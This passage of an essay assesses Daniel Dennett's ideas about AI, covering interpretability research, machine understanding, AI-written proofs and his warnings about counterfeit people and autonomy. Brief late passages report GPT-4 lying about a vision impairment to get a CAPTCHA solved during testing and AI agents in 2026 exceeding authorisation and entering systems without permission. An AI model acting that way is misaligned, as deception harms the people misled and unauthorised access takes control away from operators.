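The researchers found something closer to foresight in the model's poetry. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" become active before the model starts writing the next line, which ends with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model began working towards "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for a rhyme word they had chosen, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. In Dennett's terms this looks Popperian, since the model has candidate words available before it settles on one. The researchers found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined.

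These were their successes. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even their best diagrams capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Single neurons

Lindsey and colleagues built substitute features because a network's neurons seemed unreadable. Many neurons respond to several things that appear unrelated. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts than neurons, so unrelated concepts have to share neurons.

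Nick Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the early evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. He estimates that about 90% of these cases have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He thinks most of the apparent jumble arises as neurons extend their jobs to neighbouring ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

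Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity is included. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper he co-wrote, offers a more practical test. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that would make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions worked less well for the harder task of predicting how strongly the neuron responds to each word.

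Anthropic's researchers reached a compatible result by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron helps a model produce the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases, although it seems to mix two unrelated subjects if we look only at the inputs.

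According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because someone could label every neuron in a network and still not know how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

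Two leading laboratories have scaled back their ambitions for interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from complete reverse engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards detecting and explaining misbehaviour. One of his reasons is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what the models write. Reverse engineering has improved a great deal since 2017, as Dennett hoped, but the systems have changed faster.

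### What Dennett thought the machines lacked

Even a complete explanation of a network would leave open whether the network understands anything. Dennett had three main reasons for doubt. The first was that deep learning is parasitic on human understanding. A translation program, for example, learns from documents that bilingual people have already translated, and its success depends on their grasp of both languages. The second was that the systems have no goals of their own and don't monitor their own thinking, so nothing prompts them to check an odd answer. He repeated both points in a 2019 essay on AI as a tool. The third was that a system that extracts patterns from what people have produced will miss anything really new.

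Dennett did not think these limits were permanent. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he said that people are "robots made of robots made of robots" and that conscious AI is therefore possible in principle. He did not expect to see it, partly because the world already has plenty of conscious agents and he thought the artificial ones would be worse.

The charge of parasitism is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns where a system's competence came from, and people also get most of what they know from others. Dennett held that a process with no understanding produced brains that understand. If that is possible, the origin of a system's competence can't settle whether it comprehends. We have to look at what the system can do and how it does it.

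Judging a system only by what it can do is also risky, since a machine with a big enough store of prepared answers would seem to understand whatever people had thought to ask. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, criticises Microsoft researchers for judging GPT's intelligence from the outside and argues that we should examine the mechanisms. The blogger jacktlab, in *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, uses Dennett's fable to explain what we might look for. If a machine far smaller than Al's and Bo's could predict the lights, it couldn't be reproducing all their operations, so the reasonable explanation would be that it had found a simpler rule. The blogger calls this "understanding", in quotation marks, and doesn't claim that the machine has mental states.

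### Mechanisms that might count as understanding

The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argued in 2025 that three kinds of structure inside language models are signs of understanding. On their account, features let a model represent a concept, connections between features let it represent facts, and circuits let it apply a general procedure instead of recalling stored answers.

A small network trained to add numbers on a kind of clock face shows the difference between memorising answers and calculating them. At first it memorised its examples and failed on new ones. After much more training it got new sums right, because it had replaced the stored answers with a compact method, which was to turn the numbers into angles and add them. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 is 240° and 6 is 180°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2, so 8 plus 6 is 2.

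Large models can use less elegant methods. Asked which month comes eight months after June, Llama-3.1-8B adds 8 + 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than using a circle with twelve positions. The group of just 28 neurons that does this addition is also used for ordinary sums, days and hours, which is good evidence of a general procedure.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that people who use these models can't avoid asking what the models understand. They imagine a doctor who gets a surprising diagnosis from a model that scores 95% on a medical test. She can't tell from the score whether this unusual case is among the 5% the model gets wrong. She needs to know whether the model is following the causes of the disease or just matching phrases. They argue that this is a question about understanding, even if she doesn't use the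 word.

Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain below the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. As it produced this answer, features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention, were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. So the original answer depended on a representation of the disease. However, the symptoms were typical of pre-eclampsia, and one case can't show how the model would handle a patient who was harder to diagnose.

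Queloz and Beckmann point out that several mechanisms of uneven quality usually contribute to an answer, and that these can help, duplicate or overwhelm one another. They cite a study that searched the language model GPT-2 twenty times for the circuit behind a single ability and found several circuits that could produce it, with little overlap between them. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors, so that the jury delivers one verdict even though no juror has grasped the whole case.

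If a person adds well, we expect them to be able to explain addition, because in people the two abilities usually go together. Claude can add and can recite the school method, but it doesn't use that method to add. Queloz and Beckmann therefore attribute understanding to a model only where it has mechanisms that reflect the structure of the subject, are reliably used, and control the output. Their account is compatible with Dennett's view that comprehension comes in degrees, but on their account a single scale from termites to Gaudí seems too simple for language models, because a model can be near the top for one task and near the bottom for another that people would consider part of the same skill.

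### Theorems by machine

AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s.

The theorem concerds two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Both sums get longer as the table grows, reaching more than two quintillion terms for a table of 20 rows. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps at that size. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the new proofs establish that none exists. The number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power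 of the table's size.

This refutes Dennett's claim about novelty, at least as a general limit on systems that learn from human work. No training text contained a proof of VP ≠ VNP, because nobody had one. Even if the systems only recombined existing techniques, Andrew Wiles also built his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from other people's mathematics, and Dennett didn't think less of it for that.

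The claim about parasitism is still historically accurate, because people posed the problem, defined its terms and wrote the mathematics from which the systems learned. But it no longer supports the conclusion that the systems can only repeat what people already understand. The claim about goals is unaffected, since a system can prove a theorem that somebody else chose. Whether the systems monitor themselves is harder to judge. A long proof requires something to catch mistakes, but an external program that checks each attempt can catch some of them.

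Dennett held that comprehension comes in degrees, and he never said that machines would comprehend nothing. He could therefore grant these systems a large share of mathematical comprehension while denying them the autonomy and social life that he thought full comprehension required. But he couldn't keep raising the requirement, because denying that any mathematical achievement could count toward comprehension would mean adopting the all-or-nothing view he rejected.

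Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean does this without understanding what a permanent is, just as Turing's clerks could do their work without knowing what arithmetic was. A person who can't follow the proof can still rely on the result after confirming two much smaller things, that Lean's rules are sound and that the formal statement really means VP ≠ VNP. That person then knows that the theorem is true but not why. The reasons are written down in the proof, so mathematicians can study them. But the proof doesn't explain how the network came up with them, and Lean doesn't check that.

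Mathematics is unusual in letting people check an answer so thoroughly without trusting whoever found it. The doctor who gets a surprising diagnosis from a model has no equivalent of Lean, so it still matters to her how the model reached its answer.

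## What Dennett feared from AI, and how his warnings have held up

Dennett had used a doctor in much the same position to explain his worry about AI. In *The Singularity* (2015), his essay for Edge, he imagined diagnostic systems more reliable than any human expert. He argued that doctors would have a moral duty to use them, and that a doctor who overruled one would be asking for a malpractice suit.

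Dennett thought the Singularity, the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence and takes over the world, had the marks of an urban legend. He argued that the idea distracted people from the more immediate danger of "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He later also warned against building artificial colleagues and against what he called counterfeit people.

### Authority and lost skills

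Dennett expected people to give up control in small, sensible steps. People already leave long sums to calculators, and satellite navigation keeps track of where you are better than you can. He saw nothing wrong with this as long as people kept up their own skills and did not delude themselves about what the machines understood, but he doubted they would do either. Users of ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, had readily believed that it understood them, and people who believe this will ask a machine for more than it can do.

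The medical example is about skills rather than delusion. A doctor who defers to a system that outperforms her hasn't given it authority beyond its competence. But if she defers for years, she may no longer notice its mistakes or be able to cope when it stops working.

*What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (Maden, 2024) quotes the remedies Dennett proposed in the last chapter of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. Dennett wanted people to ridicule needlessly humanlike features, such as warm voices and scripted jokes. He wanted the law to require advertisements to list a system's known shortcomings, as drug advertisements list side effects. He thought makers who deliberately hid those shortcomings should go to jail.

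He went further in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), an essay for Wired, where he proposed that operators of powerful systems be licensed, as pharmacists and crane operators are. To get a licence, they would have to pass a reversed Turing test. In Turing's test, a machine tries to convince a judge that it is human. Dennett's version tests the judge, who has to find the system's weaknesses before being allowed to use it. He expected insurers to press manufacturers to look for the same weaknesses first.

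The essay also compares lost skills to an episode in evolution. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but our primate ancestors ate so much fruit that they lost the ability, and now we have to get the vitamin from food. Dennett thought tools become necessities in the same way.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues tested for this kind of loss in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that marks suspected growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those they performed without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

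That is a large drop for so short a time, and Dennett's rule "use it or lose it" predicts it. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so the patients or the workload may have changed too. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than their rate before they had it and suggests that something else did change. The study is a good reason to look for lost skills elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that AI caused this loss.

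Losing a skill is often harmless. Dennett's example, from his 2019 debate with the philosopher David Chalmers, was extracting square roots by hand, a skill that hardly anyone still has or misses. Finding adenomas is different because doctors still sometimes work without the software, and when they do use it, someone has to catch any it fails to detect.

"Clueless" is no longer a good description of systems that prove theorems. But the warning doesn't depend on that word, since people can give even a very capable system more authority than it can handle.

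### Tools or colleagues

By 2019 Dennett's slogan was that we should build smart tools, not artificial colleagues. A colleague can take responsibility for a decision. He had once asked students at Tufts to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, and he thought the hard part was the penalty for breaking the contract. Locking up an AI barely inconveniences it, and dismantling it does not kill it if somebody has kept a copy. An agent with so little to lose can't make a credible promise. Dennett wrote that people would be in the same position if they could back themselves up every week. Someone could dive off a high bridge on Saturday and be restored on Sunday from Friday's copy.

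He therefore condemned humanlike touches as "false advertising". He also admitted that people who learn to resist them acquire an "ugly talent", because refusing to treat an apparent person as a person resembles racism.

In a conversation with Dennett in Brooklyn on 9 March 2019, which Edge published the following month, Chalmers accepted that Dennett's plan was attractive but doubted that it was realistic. A navigation app first suggests a route for you to drive, and then Tesla adds a button that lets the car follow the route by itself. Chalmers expected the same to happen in finance and war, where a system that has to wait for a person would lose to one that doesn't. An army might start with software that advises soldiers on targets, but in a serious conflict it would be under great pressure to let the software fire.

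They disagreed partly because they meant different things by "autonomy". Dennett equated it with free will. Chalmers thought that, for questions of safety, a system is autonomous if it has a wide range of goals and the power to achieve them, whether or not it is conscious. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had raised the same point in a question he sent in, asking whether there couldn't be very competent programs that pursue goals without being conscious, and so are neither tools nor colleagues. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems could lack consciousness, but he did not say whether they would be tools or colleagues.

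Dennett described two ways of building an agent. Engineers could design its goals from the top down, which he thought would be brittle and much harder than people supposed. Or they could let systems learn and evolve from the bottom up, in which case "we will not be in control". He wasn't deeply afraid yet, because he thought both projects were orders of magnitude too difficult. He estimated that IBM's Watson amounted to a fraction of one percent of an intelligent, conscious AI.

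Chalmers was right about the incentives. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and people buy them because checking every step would take the time they hoped to save. Both men were too cautious about timing. In 2019 Chalmers did not expect anything near general human intelligence within twenty years. According to Tufts Now's *Can AI Be Conscious?*, by October 2025 he saw a significant chance of conscious language models within five or ten years. Speaking at a symposium in Dennett's honour, he added, in Dennett's spirit, that being able to create such systems doesn't mean we should.

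### Counterfeit people

Before Dennett published his third warning, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser had built an imitation of him, which they describe in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, further on Dennett's writings and put ten philosophical questions to him and to the model. For each question, they collected four of the model's answers without choosing the best ones. Participants then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

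Guessing would give a score of 20%. The 25 experts on Dennett's work averaged 51%, well short of the 80% the researchers had predicted. Readers of philosophy blogs scored 48%, and ordinary participants did little better than chance. The imitation was easier because participants saw only single short answers and couldn't ask follow-up questions. Even so, the experts were wrong about half the time, and the model was an early one. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* suggests that this experience may have contributed to Dennett's alarm.

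In May 2023 Dennett published "The Problem With Counterfeit People" in The Atlantic. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces long extracts. He compared AI systems that pass as human to counterfeit money, which societies punish severely because it undermines trust. He called these systems "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". People naturally take the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly, so even experts will find such systems hard to resist. Whoever controls them can exploit people's fears, capture their attention and talk them into opinions that leave them open to more manipulation. Others will stop paying attention. Dennett argued that both outcomes deprive democracy of the informed consent it depends on.

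Dennett wanted governments to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along. He modeled his technical proposal on the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on banknotes that many photocopiers detect and refuse to copy. Under his proposal, AI companies would put a similar watermark in everything their systems produce, and makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that detects it and displays a warning. Removing a watermark would bring "horrific penalties". Companies would also be strictly liable for misuse of their products, so a victim would not have to prove negligence or bad intent.

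A watermark of this kind works only if AI companies and device makers cooperate. A lasting pattern is also easier to hide in a picture than in a paragraph, which anyone can reword.

Splice Today's *i am the most dangerous artifact in human history* complains that Dennett never made clear what he wanted to punish, and asks whether he meant ChatGPT. The most sensible reading is that he wanted to punish deception, so a chatbot that plainly identifies itself as one would be legal, but using the same model to make phone calls under a human name would not.

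In *Counterfeit digital persons*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023) doubts Dennett's comparison with counterfeit money. Forged coins mainly harmed the sovereign, whose power depended on controlling the currency, and they sometimes helped trade when genuine coins were scarce. Countries reduced the penalties for forgery as power passed to parliaments. Schliesser also thinks that Dennett asks too much of democracy, which gets by with badly informed voters because parties, the press and interest groups make up for some of what they don't know. He takes the risk seriously, but he worries that fear of fakes could lead governments to create a surveillance society in which everyone constantly has to prove that they are human.

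His history weakens the analogy more than it weakens the argument. Even if forgers did little harm to medieval trade, a mother who gets a call in her son's voice asking for money still needs to know whether the caller is her son.

### Two objections to the word "counterfeit"

Philosophical Disquisitions ends its critique by pointing out that many of the harms Dennett listed don't require anything humanlike. A video app can capture people's attention with a ranking formula that nobody mistakes for a person, and a government can spread lies with human employees. This objection applies to Dennett's passage about attention and control, and banning impersonation would do little about ranking formulas. The objection doesn't apply to his argument about trust, because if the voice on the phone may be a machine, people have reason to doubt real callers too. Human impostors can also cause such doubt,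 but they have to spend time on each victim, while software can call thousands of people at once.

Another objection is that Dennett's own views don't allow him to call chatbots "counterfeit" people. He held that a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behavior. He also ridiculed the idea of philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like conscious people but have no consciousness. He thought the idea incoherent because anything that did everything a conscious person does, inside and out, would be conscious. On these views, a convincing chatbot would seem to be a real person.

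But a zombie has to do much more than pass for human in a conversation. It matches a person in everything, including how it remembers, plans and reflects on its own thoughts. A chatbot may match a person for a few minutes of text and then fail at something no person would. The intentional stance also works better for some systems than for others. A commenter at Daily Nous observed that Dennett wrote only about counterfeit people, never about counterfeit intentional systems, and never held that the two were the same. As Schliesser puts it, whatever is true of intentional systems is true of persons, but not the other way round. For example, a chess program wants to win, in Dennett's sense, but nobody considers it a person.

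Noetic Engines' *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* treats the zombie objection as a serious one, and its author raised it with Dennett. After their correspondence, the author concluded that Dennett allowed for conscious beings that are not persons. That fits Dennett's argument about contracts, in which a robot does not count as a person because nobody can hold it to a promise, whatever it may feel.

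But if an AI someday met every requirement for being a person, Dennett would have to stop calling it a counterfeit person. He could do so consistently, since he thought such an AI possible in principle. It could still be a counterfeit human being. If it told a widower that it was a retired nurse from Leeds, it would be lying, just as a person who made up the same story would be.

### What changed after 2017

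In 2017 Dennett worried that people would trust machines too much, but by 2023 he was more worried that they would stop trusting one another. Language models were the main reason for the change. He had repeatedly cited Watson's inability to hold a conversation as a sign of how far AI had to go. In Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), he admitted that he had not anticipated systems like ChatGPT.

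He also came to think that AI systems might evolve. In the Atlantic essay he wrote that "unlike nuclear bombs, these weapons can reproduce". In the Tufts interview he reasoned that software can evolve because it copies itself very accurately and mutates very fast. He drew on Darwin's observation that domestication depends on controlling reproduction. People decide which cows breed but not which rats do, though rats have evolved to live alongside us. Pigs that escape from farms can do great damage. Dennett thought that software whose reproduction people don't control had already arrived.

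The idea wasn't entirely new to him. In the debate with Chalmers he had mentioned Susan Blackmore's "temes", cultural items that machines copy without human help, and imagined a song that sells a million copies before any person has heard it. Three months later, in Shevlin's 2019 *Interview with Daniel Dennett*, he agreed with a version of the claim that advanced AI would be a new kind of replicator, and said this was why people should prevent it. In 2023 he thought it was happening.

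Dennett's 2023 argument doesn't mention differences in reproduction, which natural selection also needs. Some AI models are copied more than others, but people still mostly decide which ones, which makes the models more like domesticated cows than wild rats. *The Selfish Machine* accepts that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger, but expects human control to keep selection from favouring selfish ones. Maarten Boudry, who co-wrote the paper, discussed it with Dennett in November 2023. Boudry (2024) recalls in *Farewell to a Beautiful Mind* that Dennett was very worried about rogue AIs dominating humanity and thought the paper too optimistic.

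Yet in The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024), published about a week after he died, Dennett responded "Yawn!" to the idea of a conscious AI enslaving everyone. The two reports can be reconciled. He was bored by the story of a superior mind that wants to rule, but a replicator can do harm without a mind or a wish to rule. Viruses, for example, have killed millions of people. He never explained the distinction in these terms, however, and the last interview gives no hint of what he told Boudry.

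One piece of his evidence was also unreliable. He told Tufts Now that GPT-4 had realised it was being tested, escaped control and tricked a person into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The model did write the lie, claiming to have a vision impairment, but it had not escaped. The testers had set it the task and carried out its actions on the web.

### Fakes, companions and agents

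The imitations soon became as convincing as Dennett had feared. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of young person, judges chose it over the real human 73% of the time. Without those detailed instructions, they chose it only 36% of the time. The disguise therefore depended heavily on someone's decision to create it, and Dennett wanted the law to punish that kind of decision.

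Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argues in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* (2026) that events have proved Dennett right. He describes a Canadian who lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to a faked video of Prime Minister Mark Carney, a story he heard from a friend of the victim. He also reports that people can now have an AI agent phone others and pretend to be human. Such cases show that the fakes fool some people, but they don't establish the general collapse of trust that Dennett predicted, for which there is much less evidence.

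Dennett expected the biggest market for humanlike AI to be care for the elderly, and he disliked the thought of millions of old people settling for a fake companion. Teenagers took to such companions early. In a 2025 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. Most presumably knew they were talking to a machine, so the comparison with forged money doesn't fit these companions well. Dennett's older complaint, that humanlike touches lead people to expect more understanding than the machine has, fits them better.

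Legislators have adopted the mildest of Dennett's remedies. In a 2017 passage that Maden quotes, he wrote that people should know when they are dealing with a computer. The EU's AI Act now requires providers to make this clear unless it is already obvious. California requires the same of companion chatbots that could mislead a reasonable person, with reminders at least every three hours if the operator knows the user is a minor. These laws rely on fines and damages rather than prison, and they do not ban humanlike chatbots. They are also easiest to enforce against companies that regulators can locate, and a fraudster who impersonates a prime minister is already breaking the law.

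In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised, and some got into computer systems that they had no permission to enter. Dennett had told Chalmers that he was afraid of people giving AI systems "more autonomy than they can handle". This fits well with how the agents came to have so much freedom, as people delegated more and more to them because each step was useful. But the agents did damage because they were good at finding ways to complete a task, including ways that nobody had approved, and not because they were clueless. This is closer to what Chalmers described, a system with goals and the power to achieve them, which Dennett had thought was a distant prospect.

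Laws against impersonation could not have prevented these incidents, since the operators knew that their agents were machines. Dennett's neglected 2019 proposal, which would require operators to find a system's weaknesses before getting a licence, is more relevant. Under it, they would at least have had to ask what the agent might do when the permitted route was blocked.
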